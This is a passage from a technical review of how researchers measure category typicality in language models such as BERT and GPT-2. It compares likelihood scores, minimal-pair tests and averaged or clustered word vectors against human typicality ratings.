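When the category stays the same, the denominator on the right is the same for every exemplar, so ranking exemplars by p(bird | exemplar) should give the same order as ranking them by the corrected ratio, without estimating how common each exemplar is. Holtzman and colleagues showed the benefit with a question about why a bar closed. The log-probability of the answer "it was 3 AM" was about −16, and that of "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, though both are equally good explanations. When they put the answer first and scored "the bar closed" instead, the log-probability was about −12 for both answers.

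In practice the two directions can still disagree, because the probabilities come from different sentences and don't have to satisfy Bayes' rule across them. When the category is scored, other possible next words also still compete with it. Writers often call a penguin a flightless bird, so after "A penguin is a" an incremental model may give much of its probability to "flightless". This lowers the score of "bird" for a reason related to typicality but distinct from it.

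### Typicality in "A robin is a bird"

Misra and colleagues used the template "An X is a Y" to score how likely the category word was given the exemplar, for all 565 items in Rosch's ten categories. They scored only the category word to reduce the influence of the exemplar's frequency, to avoid the inflated scores of words split into several tokens, such as "ostrich", and to prevent the choice of "a" or "an" before the exemplar from affecting the result.

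They tested the incremental models GPT and GPT-2 and the masked models BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA, most in several sizes, along with compressed versions of three of them. For the masked models, they used Wang and Cho's method of hiding one token at a time. The rank correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Outside the ALBERT family, larger models' scores generally correlated more strongly with the human ratings.

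For comparison, they built a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from counts of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. "A robin is a bird" has five words, so the model can use the whole sentence if it occurs in Wikipedia and shorter pieces of it if not. The 5-gram model had the lowest correlation, but it was close to those of two versions of ALBERT and the compressed GPT-2 and RoBERTa. At least for these models, much of the agreement with people could therefore come from phrases that occur in text, without any more general representation of birds.

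Misra and colleagues also split each category into a more typical and a less typical half. Every model gave the typical half higher scores on average, but the difference was smaller than in the human ratings. This comparison is weaker evidence than the correlations because it required rescaling both the ratings and the log-probabilities to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a few extremely low log-probabilities would push the others close together and make the difference look small.

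Misra and colleagues don't state whether they pooled all ten categories to compute the correlations or averaged over them, but the significance levels suggest pooling. They report p < 0.001 for every model. Even with 60 items, the most in any category, a correlation of 0.24 would have a p-value of about 0.06. With all 565 items pooled, the p-value would be far below 0.001.

Pooling matters because the category words differ in probability. The template, if followed literally, produces "A chair is a furniture", which is poor English, so all furniture may score low regardless of typicality. The invented example below shows how much this can change the result.

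| Exemplar | Category | Rank from people | Rank from model |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | furniture | 1 | 4 |
| robin | bird | 2 | 1 |
| desk | furniture | 3 | 5 |
| owl | bird | 4 | 2 |
| rug | furniture | 5 | 6 |
| penguin | bird | 6 | 3 |

Within each category the model orders the exemplars exactly as people do, so both correlations are 1. Pooling all six exemplars lowers the correlation to 0.2. Pooling could also raise a correlation if the categories with more probable names had more typical exemplars on average.

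When Renner and colleagues repeated the test with the standard BERT, the correlation with the American norms averaged 0.396 across categories. It ranged from 0.100 for tools to 0.682 for vehicles, so a single figure for a model hides large differences between categories.

### From robins to all birds

In a second experiment, Misra and colleagues tested whether models, like people, extend an unfamiliar property to all birds more readily from robins than from penguins. Daniel Osherson and colleagues had described this effect in people in 1990. The equivalent score for a model is

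log p(All birds can dax. | Robins can dax.),

where "dax" is a made-up word, so the model has no earlier association between the property and any bird. With 15 to 30 such properties per category, there were 12,180 pairs of premise and conclusion.

A model can produce a high score without drawing a conclusion about birds. It might repeat "can dax" because the phrase has just occurred, or respond to the word "robins" without using the sentence as a whole. Misra and colleagues measured repetition by replacing the category in the conclusion with an unrelated one, such as fruits. They measured the effect of single words by shuffling the words of the premise ten times. Together, the two controls explained 43% of the variance in the original scores, and repetition accounted for almost all of that.

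They then used regression to remove the controls' contribution. Ignoring the tiny effect of shuffling, the adjusted score was the original minus 0.68 times the score for the unrelated category. For example, suppose the premise about robins gives a score of −20 for all birds and −25 for all fruits, while the premise about penguins gives −19 and −22. The original score is higher for penguins, but the adjusted score is higher for robins, at −20 + 17 = −3 compared with −19 + 15 = −4 for penguins. This adjustment resembles dividing by a base rate, except that the amount to subtract is estimated from the data.

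After the adjustment, the correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.45. Incremental models did slightly better than masked models of similar size, and larger models had almost no advantage. The 5-gram model gave the same score whatever the premise, because the exemplar was too far back to fall within its context. This makes the result better evidence than the first experiment that the models' use of typicality goes beyond memorized short phrases. However, Osherson's study had too few items, so the scores were compared with ratings of how typical the exemplars are, which doesn't show how closely the models match people's actual inferences. Misra and colleagues took the modest correlations in both experiments to mean that text alone is not enough to learn typicality.

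### Predicting the exemplar from the category

Renner and colleagues used BERT in the other direction, to estimate the probability of an exemplar given its category, p(exemplar | category), which they considered closer to the task people had done. They defined two versions of this measure.

BERT-MLM, named after masked language modeling, uses ordinary sentences. For each category, they sampled 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain the category word, hid that word and recorded the probability of each exemplar in its place. In "The ___ built its nest in the hedge", for example, "robin" should be more probable than "penguin". An exemplar's score is its average probability over the sentences:

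score = (1/N) × sum over the N sentences of p(exemplar | sentence with the category word hidden)

If the exemplar has several pieces, its probability in a sentence is the product of the pieces' probabilities. The sentences help with ambiguous exemplars, since most contexts of "fruit" suit the fruit sense of "orange" better than the color, but not with ambiguous category words, for which the sample may include phrases like "the fruit of their labor". The formula averages probabilities rather than their logarithms, so a few sentences can dominate the score. A single sentence that gives an exemplar a probability of 0.5 adds as much as 5,000 sentences that give it 0.0001.

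BERT-MLM-Taxo replaces the sampled sentences with a single taxonomic one, such as "A ___ is a bird", and scores how likely the exemplar is to fill the blank. The exemplar and the category help disambiguate each other, but the sentence is less like BERT's training text.

To avoid the "ostrich" problem, BERT-MLM-Taxo hides all the pieces of an exemplar at once, a method that Kauf and Ivanova later found to penalize split words too heavily. Rare words are more likely to be split, so the method puts them at a further disadvantage. Neither version divides by a base rate. That may partly explain why BERT-MLM-Taxo did better than Misra and colleagues' method on the British norms, which partly follow word frequency, and worse on the American norms, which hardly follow it.

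### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, with one true and the other false. The model passes if it gives the true one the higher score. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, used this design to test properties, for instance by comparing

log p(can fly. | A robin) with log p(can fly. | A penguin).

The scored words are the same in both sentences, so their frequency and length cancel out. The design also avoids two problems of cloze templates, because the scored phrase can have any length and researchers don't have to list other acceptable answers. It can also test category membership, for example with the property "is a mammal" and the pair walrus and shark.

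The properties came from a study in which 123 people listed properties of everyday things. People leave out much of what they know. For example, participants listed "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals, so an earlier project had filled such gaps by hand. The final set had 49,280 pairs covering 3,645 properties.

A pair's difficulty depends on its false member. For "has striped patterns", the true member might be a zebra and the false one a horse (close in WordNet), a deer (many shared properties), a giraffe (a word used in similar contexts) or a bat (chosen at random). The weakest of 22 models scored 71% on random pairs, where chance is 50%. The best score on any kind of similar pair was only 76%, by GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J chose correctly against all four kinds of false member 53% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. A high score on easy pairs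 may show only that a model can make a broad distinction, such as the one between animals and drinks.

Misra and colleagues then tested whether the models would extend a property to a new member of a category, as in "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." Average accuracy on animals was 68.9%, slightly higher than the 67.1% for the plain sentences. But when a model got the plain pair wrong, it still got the corresponding "wug" pair right 41.3% of the time, so in those cases it can't have been applying a fact about the animal that it had already demonstrated.

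The final test added a competing animal. The text introduced a wug as a robin and then a dax as a penguin, and the model passed if it found "can fly" more probable for the wug than for the dax. Average accuracy fell to 47.2%, about chance, compared with 59.2% when the penguin sentence came first. The larger incremental models did worst when the penguin sentence came second, and GPT-J fell 26.2 points below chance. A result so far below chance suggests that the models tended to attach the property to whichever new word came last. The experiment had no human comparison, and all of these models are now old, so it is most useful for showing that a good score on simple pairs can depend on the absence of distracting words.

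### Properties in changing contexts

Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, applied likelihood scores to newer models and to 199 pairs of a category and a property, such as airplanes and "fast". They measured the gap between the property and whatever word the model finds most probable:

G = log p(property | context) − log p(most probable word | context)

G is 0 when the property is the top prediction and negative otherwise. If "fast" has a probability of 0.02 after "Airplanes are" and the top word has a probability of 0.1, G is log(0.02/0.1), or about −1.6. G adjusts for how widely the model spreads its probability in a given context. It doesn't adjust for how common the property word is, but each comparison uses the same property word.

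They compared five kinds of context, which a model with flexible knowledge should score in this order, from highest to lowest:

1. Strengthening: "Airplanes with strong engines are fast"
2. Plain: "Airplanes are fast"
3. Irrelevant: "Red airplanes are fast"
4. Weakening: "Airplanes with broken engines are fast"
5. Contradictory: "Slow airplanes are fast"

The plain and irrelevant contexts may be roughly equal. The models were ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sizes of OLMo 3, a family released in 2025. Both families have public training data. The table shows how often the models put neighboring contexts in the right order.

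| Comparison | Share correct | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening above plain | 81.9% (smallest Pythia) to 49.7% (largest OLMo 3) | worsens |
| Plain at or above irrelevant | 71.4% (smallest Pythia) to 95.5% (two of the larger Pythias) | improves |
| Irrelevant above weakening | 44.7% to 58.3% | stays near chance |
| Weakening above contradictory | 10.1% to 24.1% | stays low |

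The first two trends may have the same cause. If a larger model assigns "fast" the highest probability after the phrase "Airplanes are", then adding any words to the phrase lowers the score. The model will pass the comparison with "red" and fail the one with "strong engines", regardless of what those words mean. Mun and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize the plain statement more strongly.

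Their training experiment, which used a small model trained from scratch on stories about two made-up categories, supports this. In the stories, "pezzdens" are fast and "valins" are poor. When the stories only repeated the plain rule, the model scored the plain sentence at least as high as one with an irrelevant circumstance 90% of the time, but it scored a sentence with a strengthening circumstance above the plain one only 3% of the time. When the stories described circumstances that strengthen or weaken the property, the first figure fell to 35% and the second rose to 62%.

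The very low scores in the last row may have a simpler explanation. Mun and colleagues made the contradictory contexts from antonyms, and "slow" often occurs near "fast", so it could raise the probability of "fast" for the same reason that BERT predicted "bird" after "A robin is not a". The model's predictions still fail to fit the context, but this doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge that broken engines slow airplanes down.

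Mun and colleagues checked whether G reflects what the models write by having them continue prompts such as "Red airplanes are known for being". Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether each continuation implied the property. These judgments had a rank correlation of 0.88 with G, but across only 12 points, each an average for one of the comparisons in a set of models. Dividing the data more finely into 36 points gave a correlation of 0.82. The agreement is therefore evidence that G identifies which comparisons are hard overall, but much weaker evidence that G is right for a particular pair such as airplanes and "fast".

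### Categories made of invented words

Researchers never know exactly what a model has read about a real category such as robins. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by inventing eight creatures with names like "hodger" and arranging them in a tree of categories. They never named the categories, but creatures in the same category shared more properties, each a made-up verb and adverb such as "gruffles deakly". They mixed sentences about these creatures into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models.

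One creature also had an extra property, P, which its closest relative (the target) never had in training. Each of the six creatures in other categories had an extra property of its own. If a model has learned the categories, it should extend P to the target more readily than it extends the other six properties, C₁ to C₆. For each sentence template, the score is

log p(P | target) − the average of log p(C₁ | target), …, log p(C₆ | target),

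and the final figure, the induction advantage, averages this over 12 templates, ten of which didn't occur in training.

The first tests compared the likelihoods of entire phrases, such as "gruffres branely" and "crambles peedly". The results were unreliable and changed from one set of invented words to the next. Some names resembled real words, as "cokol" resembles *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon. After some names, the model spread its probability over many possible next words, so the score depended heavily on how much probability it gave to made-up verbs in general.

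Sobotka and colleagues therefore gave the competing properties the same verb and scored only the adverb. For example, they would compare "branely" with "peedly" after "hodger gruffres", since both are equally grammatical there. They also matched the adverbs for number of tokens, so that neither had an advantage from being shorter, and made sure that no two began with the same token, so that the difference showed up at the first token scored.

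With this method, the models extended P to the target more strongly than they extended the other properties. The difference disappeared when the training text left out the shared properties, so the effect came from the categories and not from the names. Unlike the correlations with human norms, this result can't be due to phrases about real animals in the models' earlier training text.

Given the same invented sentences, larger models showed a smaller induction advantage, although they memorized individual facts faster. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model that can store each fact separately has less need to group the creatures. They varied model size but not the amount of text about the creatures, so larger models may need more examples before they generalize in the same way.

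## Turning token vectors into word vectors

A likelihood score depends on all the other words that could fill the same position. Comparing a model's internal vectors avoids this dependence, but each token vector belongs to a single occurrence of a word, while the norms describe robins in general. The researcher therefore has to combine token vectors from many sentences into a single type-level vector for the word.

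### Averaging over sentences

The usual construction has five steps:

1. Collect sentences that contain the word.
2. Run the model on each sentence and record the word's vector at one layer.
3. If the tokenizer splits the word, combine the vectors of its pieces into one.
4. Average the resulting vectors over all the sentences.
5. Do the same for the category word, and compute the cosine of the two averages.

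Renner and colleagues call this method BERT-Avg. They sampled 300 Wikipedia sentences for each exemplar and each category word, always in the singular, and repeated the calculation at every layer. With n sentences, the vector for "robin" is

v(robin) = (1/n) × (robin₁ + robin₂ + … + robinₙ),

where robin₁ is the token vector from one sentence, robin₂ from another, and so on. The typicality score is the cosine of v(robin) and v(bird).

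Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared ways of combining token vectors into one word vector. To combine the pieces of a split word, they tried the mean, the minimum or maximum of each entry, and the last piece alone. To combine a word's vectors from different sentences, they tried the mean, minimum and maximum. The mean worked best for both, in BERT and in the other models they tested.

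They chose a method without training so that whatever they found in the averaged vectors would come from the model. Gupta and Jaggi (2021) instead trained new static embeddings from a model's token vectors by extending one of the procedures behind Word2Vec. These embeddings outperformed both ordinary static embeddings and those from earlier conversion methods. They are harder to use as a probe, though, because some of the knowledge in them may come from the extra training.

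The source of the sentences also matters, because the average reflects the uses of a word that are common there. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) took its English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, where the word "robin" is probably rare.

A smaller problem is that BERT's input can hold two sentences. The model adds one fixed vector to every token of the first sentence and a different one to every token of the second. Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, show that part of this difference persists through all the layers, so the vector for "robin" depends slightly on which sentence the word was in. Feeding BERT one sentence at a time avoids this.

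### Cheaper alternatives

BERT-Avg took Renner and colleagues about three hours on a graphics processor. Giving the model the word alone is much faster. This looks like the closest match to a rating form, but BERT probably never saw isolated words in training. Bommasani and colleagues found that averaging over sentences did much better. Vulić and colleagues sometimes found only a small difference. When they used the vectors to match English words with their Finnish translations, the score was 0.486 for words alone and 0.503 with ten sentences per word. They also got worse results when the word's vector included those of the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of its input.

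Another method is to put every word into the same neutral sentence, such as "This is a robin". All the words then have the same context, so any difference between their vectors comes from the words. However, the sentence does not show whether "orange" means the fruit or the color, and it suits "robin" better than "furniture".

The method that takes the least computation is to use the word's static embedding from the input layer, which does not require running the model. On some tests, this embedding does almost as well as vectors from the best later layer.

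### How many sentences, and which layer

Most of the evidence on these choices comes from word similarity tests. People rate how alike two words are, and researchers compute the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines between the words' vectors. Bommasani and colleagues used four such tests, with 2,005 different words in total. The table gives their results for the standard BERT on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs, and SimVerb-3500, a set of 3,500 verb pairs. The numbers in brackets are the layers that did best.

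| Sentences in total | Average per word | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.457 (1) | 0.304 (1) |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| 500,000 | 250 | 0.512 (3) | 0.385 (4) |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.513 (3) | 0.395 (4) |

More sentences gave better results and moved the best layer upward. In the larger, 24-layer BERT, the best layer for SimLex-999 rose from 1 to 15 as the total number of sentences went from 100,000 to a million. Bommasani and colleagues think this is because a word's vectors vary more from sentence to sentence in the later layers, so a good average takes more sentences.

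Vulić and colleagues, in contrast, found only marginal gains from using 100 sentences per word instead of ten. The two results are compatible. Bommasani and colleagues drew their sentences at random, so common words appeared in far more sentences than average and some rare words appeared in none. For those rare words, they used the vector of the word without a sentence around it. Part of the gain they found between 10,000 and 100,000 sentences probably came from giving rare words some context.

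The next table shows Vulić and colleagues' English results by layer, with up to 100 sentences per word. The similarity column gives the rank correlation on 1,888 word pairs. The analogy column gives the share of correct answers to questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?"

| Layer of BERT | Similarity | Analogies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.503 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.293 |
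| 4 | 0.505 | 0.293 |
| 6 | 0.459 | 0.240 |
| 9 | 0.361 | 0.171 |
| 12 | 0.390 | 0.229 |

For similarity, the best layer improved on the input layer by only 0.01, while the top layers did far worse. Using the final layer by default would therefore give a weak probe. For analogies, the early layers clearly outperformed the input layer.

Vulić and colleagues recommend averaging over several of the lower layers, because no single layer matched the best combination. The difference is small for English similarity, where their best result with the standard BERT was 0.518 and layer 1 alone scored 0.513.

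### Crowded vectors

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vectors vary between sentences using self-similarity, the average cosine between all pairs of the word's token vectors. Self-similarity would be 1 if context made no difference. In BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo, it was generally lower in the higher layers. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they aren't ambiguous in the way "orange" is. A word's vectors therefore vary because it occurs in many kinds of sentences, not only because it has several meanings.

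A raw cosine can be misleading because the vectors of all words tend to point in similar directions. If they were spread evenly, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of "robin" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words, even though 0.95 would normally suggest that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine of random words at the same layer from the raw cosine.

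This correction does not change a rank correlation with human norms, because subtracting the same number from every score keeps them in the same order. Crowding can still change the order of the cosines. In the invented example below, every vector has the same large third entry, which carries no information about any particular word.

| Word | Vector | Cosine with "bird" | Cosine without the third entry |
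|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (1, 0, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| wren | (0.6, 0.8, 5) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| duck | (2, 2, 5) | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The shared entry makes "wren" closer to "bird" than "duck" is, when "duck" would otherwise be closer. A researcher can reduce this problem by subtracting the average vector of many words from each vector before computing cosines. Ethayarajh notes that earlier work had improved static embeddings this way. Bommasani and colleagues left their vectors unchanged so that their tests would match how people use the vectors in practice.

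Ethayarajh also found that, after a correction for crowding, a single vector explained on average less than 5% of the variation among a word's token vectors. One vector is therefore a poor substitute for the token vector of "robin" in a particular sentence. This matters less for typicality, since the norms don't concern particular sentences. Ethayarajh also condensed each word's token vectors from BERT's first layer into one vector, using their main direction of variation. The resulting vectors had a correlation of 0.315 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for fastText, two sets of ordinary static embeddings. This advantage did not clearly extend to two tests of sorting words into categories, where BERT's vectors scored 0.365 and 0.321, compared with 0.390 and 0.308 for GloVe.

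### What averaging does to ambiguous words

Suppose vectors have only two entries, and "fruit" is at (1, 0). "Orange" is at (1, 0) when it means the fruit and at (0, 1) when it means the color. "Pear" has a single meaning, and its cosine with "fruit" is 0.90. The average of the two vectors for "orange" is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with "fruit", so BERT-Avg ranks "orange" below "pear", even though the vector for "orange" as a fruit is identical to that of "fruit".

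The result also depends on how often each meaning occurs in the sample. If four out of five sentences are about the fruit, the average is (0.8, 0.2) and the cosine rises to 0.97. "Orange" ranks above "pear" once about two thirds of its sentences are about the fruit. Taking the sentences from design magazines instead of cookery books could therefore reverse the order, even with the same model and human ratings.

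Choosing sentences that use the word in the right sense would only partly solve this. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Let's Play Mono-Poly*, compared 418 English words that have one sense with 418 that have several, using ten sentences for each word. The ambiguous words had lower self-similarity in every layer of BERT, even when all ten sentences used the same sense. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that these words appeared in more varied contexts in BERT's training data.

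Mickus and colleagues found even more variation in the final layer of the larger BERT, where about a quarter of the token vectors (25.9%) were closer to another word's average vector than to their own word's. Some of these "words" were only pieces of words, which may have less consistent meanings, so the share for whole words could be lower. Still, the cosines between averaged vectors had a rank correlation of 0.705 with human ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.669 for Word2Vec. Averages can therefore be useful even when the token vectors are widely scattered.

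### Several vectors per word

One alternative is to give each word several type-level vectors, one for each cluster of its uses. People do something similar when they compare words. They think of a bishop as a member of the clergy when comparing it to a rabbi, and as a chess piece when comparing it to a rook. Chronis and Erk (2020) built such multi-prototype vectors from standard BERT in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*

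They sampled up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and grouped the word's token vectors with the k-means algorithm. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centers. It assigns each vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. The final centers, called centroids, are the word's type-level vectors. With k = 1, the only centroid is the average of all the word's sampled token vectors.

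To compare two words, Chronis and Erk took the cosine of the closest pair of centroids:

maxsim(orange, fruit) = the largest value of cos(orangeᵢ, fruitⱼ) over all i and j,

where orangeᵢ and fruitⱼ are centroids of the two words. If k-means separates the two uses of "orange" in the example above, maxsim is 1.0, and "orange" ranks above "pear". They also tried averaging the cosines of all pairs, which would give "orange" only 0.5, but maxsim always did better.

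The clusters can improve predictions without matching dictionary senses. People gave "cat" and "lion" a similarity of 6.75 out of 10. The single average predicted 5.79, and seven clusters predicted 6.33. The lion cluster that maxsim selected contained uses about lions, often tame, interacting with people, and excluded uses such as "the lion's share". The cat cluster had no obvious theme, but it excluded uses about pet cats. Excluding distracting uses may therefore matter as much as finding the right meaning.

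Chronis and Erk tested similarity separately from relatedness. "Rug" and "carpet" are similar, while "car" and "gasoline" are related but not similar. The table shows their best result on each test. BERT's first layer after the input is layer 1 in the table but layer 0 in Chronis and Erk's paper.

| Test | Ratings | Best layer | Clusters | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | similarity | 9 | 5 | 0.608 |
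| SimVerb-3500 | similarity | 8 | 7 | 0.531 |
| WordSim-353, similar pairs | similarity | 10 | 8 | 0.826 |
| WordSim-353, related pairs | relatedness | 12 | 7 | 0.665 |
| MEN | relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.793 |
| YP-130 | relatedness | 12 | 9 | 0.715 |

In Bommasani and colleagues' tests, plain averages from the same model had reached only 0.513 on SimLex-999, even with about five times as many sentences per word. The sentences came from different texts, so clustering may not explain the whole gain. The choice of model also matters. Averages from XLNet, another 2019 model, reached 0.587 when Bommasani and colleagues used a million sentences.

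Clustering works best at much later layers than plain averaging does. In early layers, a word's vectors are still similar across contexts, so averaging them loses little. Later layers contain more information about context, which averaging blurs and clustering partly preserves. On MEN, clustering lowered the scores in several of the earlier layers and raised them in the last few. Renner and colleagues found the same pattern for typicality. Plain averaging (BERT-Avg) did best at layer 1, while their version of clustering (BERT-MPro) did best at layer 10 and agreed better with the human norms than BERT-Avg did. They chose each method's best layer using the same norms they tested it on, so the scores are somewhat inflated.

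The difference between similarity and relatedness also matters for typicality, because it resembles Hampton's distinction between similarity and association. Chronis and Erk's results suggest that vectors from the last layer are more sensitive to association, so a good typicality score from that layer would be weaker evidence that a model represents what robins and other birds have in common.

### The cost of taking the maximum

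The best number of clusters varies by word and by test. Chronis and Erk avoided choosing one by pooling the centroids from every clustering up to k = 9, which worked about as well as the best single choice. In BERT-MPro, Renner and colleagues did the same up to k = 15, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 centroids per word. Comparing two words then involves 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of centroids, and only the closest pair counts.

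The pool includes the clustering with k = 1, so the cosine of the two plain averages is one of the 14,400 cosines. Maxsim can therefore never be lower than the BERT-Avg score at the same layer, and it can exceed that score most for words with the most scattered uses. Suppose the centroids for "robin" all have cosines between 0.80 and 0.84 with those for "bird", while those for "penguin" range from 0.50 to 0.88. The 0.88 might come from a small cluster of sentences listing the birds in a zoo. Maxsim would rank "penguin" above "robin", although most uses of "penguin" are further from "bird".

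If the 14,400 cosines were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be roughly four standard deviations above their mean. This effect would then add about 0.2 to a word's score if the standard deviation were 0.05, and about 0.4 if it were 0.1. The actual gain must be smaller, because the centroids come from 15 groupings of the same 300 sentences and overlap heavily, but it should still be larger for words with more scattered uses.

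Chronis and Erk's results improved with more clusters up to a point and then slowly declined. They suggest that small clusters of unusual uses make it more likely that any two words will have a close pair of clusters. One could test this by computing maxsim between each exemplar and unrelated categories. If "penguin" also came unusually close to "furniture" and "vehicle", its high score for "bird" would be weak evidence that it is a typical bird.

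Clusters also don't help with every task. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, used them to predict the properties that people list for words. They then tested whether the predicted properties of two uses of a noun differed more when the senses were further apart in WordNet. With one of their methods, using five clusters instead of a single average raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.41 for one set of property lists and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.41 for another. Most of the benefit for word similarity may come from picking the closest pair of centroids, which this task didn't involve.

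### Swapping words in a sentence

Renner and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't build word vectors at all. BERT-SentEmb starts with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that contain the category word, replaces that word with an exemplar and measures how much the vector for the whole sentence changes:

score = (1/N) × sum over the N sentences of cos(original sentence, sentence with the exemplar)

Under this method, a robin counts as a more typical bird than a penguin if replacing "bird" with "robin" changes the sentence vector less than replacing it with "penguin" does. The sentence vector is BERT's vector for the marker at the start of its input. Part of BERT's training was to judge from this marker whether one sentence followed another in the original text. The method worked best with vectors from layer 11.

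As in BERT-MLM, the surrounding sentence helps to select the exemplar's meaning. But the score also depends on things unrelated to typicality. Unless the researcher also corrects the article, replacing "fruit" with "orange" turns "a fruit" into "a orange", which puts exemplars that begin with a vowel at a disadvantage. One changed word may also affect the score less in a 100-word sentence than in a five-word one.

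Ferret (2021) swapped words in a similar way in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, but compared the token vectors of the two words instead of the sentence vectors. In a sentence about a tsunami, replacing "disaster" with "catastrophe" gave a cosine of 0.89 in ELMo, while replacing it with the broader term "misfortune" gave 0.55.

Across about 41,000 sentences, the candidates for each noun included synonyms, broader terms, exemplars, other members of the same category and neighbors from a static embedding. At BERT's layer 8, the closest candidate was a synonym in 36.7% of sentences, compared with 5.3% for a random ranking. It was an exemplar in 12.3%, slightly below the 14.5% expected by chance. This suggests that a swap mainly measures how close two words are to being synonyms. That differs from typicality, since a robin can be a very typical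 bird even though "robin" is much more specific than "bird". The result doesn't directly count against BERT-SentEmb, which compares exemplars only with each other.

### Incremental models

Most of these results come from BERT. In an incremental model, the vector for "orange" in "The orange ripened on the tree" can't reflect the words that show it is a fruit, because they come later. Collecting more sentences doesn't help if the useful words usually follow "orange". A researcher could choose sentences where the useful words come first, such as "The fruit that ripened on the tree was an orange", but such sentences are less representative of ordinary text.

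Bommasani and colleagues also averaged token vectors from GPT-2. With 100,000 sentences in total, the smaller of two GPT-2 versions scored 0.455 on SimLex-999, against 0.501 for BERT and 0.371 for GloVe. On a test that mixes similar and related words, GPT-2's input layer did better than any later layer. When Ethayarajh condensed the vectors with a different method, GPT-2 scored lower than GloVe on SimLex-999, with at most 0.174 against 0.194. The two studies used different sentences, so the condensing method may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, a low score for GPT-2's vectors is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge of word meaning.

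GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its layers may not be a good guide to those of current models. Shani and colleagues took static embeddings from much newer incremental models. These embeddings don't require choosing sentences and avoid the problem of clues that come after the word, but they leave out everything the model computes after the input layer.

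## Comparing probes of one model on the same human ratings

The scores in the preceding sections come from studies with different models, sentences and human data, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between two scores is due to the probe. Renner and colleagues compared six probes of one model, the standard version of BERT, on three sets of human norms.

They were revisiting two discouraging results. In 2019, Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman tried to predict typicality in English and Dutch from the cosine between the static embeddings of an exemplar and its category. The cosines agreed poorly with human ratings, both for embeddings built from counts of neighboring words and for those, like Word2Vec's, learned by training a program to predict neighboring words. Two years later, Misra and colleagues took the modest correlations they found between BERT and human ratings as a sign that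 text alone does not teach typicality. If another probe of BERT agreed much better with the same ratings, that inference would lose its support.

### Norms, words and sentences

The three sets of norms were Morrow and Duffy's separate ratings from younger and older British adults, and Rosch's American ratings. Renner and colleagues removed multiword entries and very small categories. They also removed any word missing from the vocabulary of a comparison method, so that every method ranked the same words. This left 682 British exemplars and 470 American ones, the latter about a sixth fewer than on Rosch's original lists. The removed words were probably rarer than average, so the scores are weak evidence about unusual exemplars.

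The Wikipedia sentences used in the probes were 5 to 200 words long, which excluded fragments such as table entries. No probe involved further training of BERT.

The table gives the average rank correlation over categories. The first three methods don't use BERT. PPMI-SVD counts which words occur within two words of each other, weights the counts by how surprising they are, and compresses them into one vector per word.

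| Method | What it scores | Younger British | Older British | Rosch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | occurrences of the exemplar in Wikipedia | 0.323 | 0.296 | 0.059 |
| PPMI-SVD | cosine of static vectors from counts | 0.236 | 0.227 | 0.294 |
| Word2Vec | cosine of static embeddings | 0.260 | 0.296 | 0.338 |
| BERT-MLM | probability of the exemplar in the category word's sentences | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.238 |
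| BERT-MLM-Taxo | probability of "robin" in "A ___ is a bird" | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.303 |
| Misra and colleagues' method | probability of "bird" in "A robin is a ___" | 0.338 | 0.280 | 0.396 |
| BERT-SentEmb | similarity of the sentence vectors before and after swapping the words | 0.381 | 0.373 | 0.289 |
| BERT-Avg | cosine of averaged token vectors | 0.428 | 0.405 | 0.298 |
| BERT-MPro | cosine of the closest pair of clusters | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.386 |

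On the British norms, Misra and colleagues' method had the lowest score of the six BERT probes. A researcher using only that method would conclude that BERT is hardly better than a word count for the younger adults and slightly worse for the older ones. BERT-MPro reached 0.473 and 0.451 with the same model and words, so Misra and colleagues' method was a weak probe for these norms.

The six BERT probes rank differently on Rosch's ratings than on the younger British norms. On Rosch's ratings, Misra and colleagues' method scored highest, just above BERT-MPro, and Word2Vec outscored the other four BERT probes. The two orders have a rank correlation of only 0.09, almost entirely because of Misra and colleagues' method. Without it, the correlation is 0.9.

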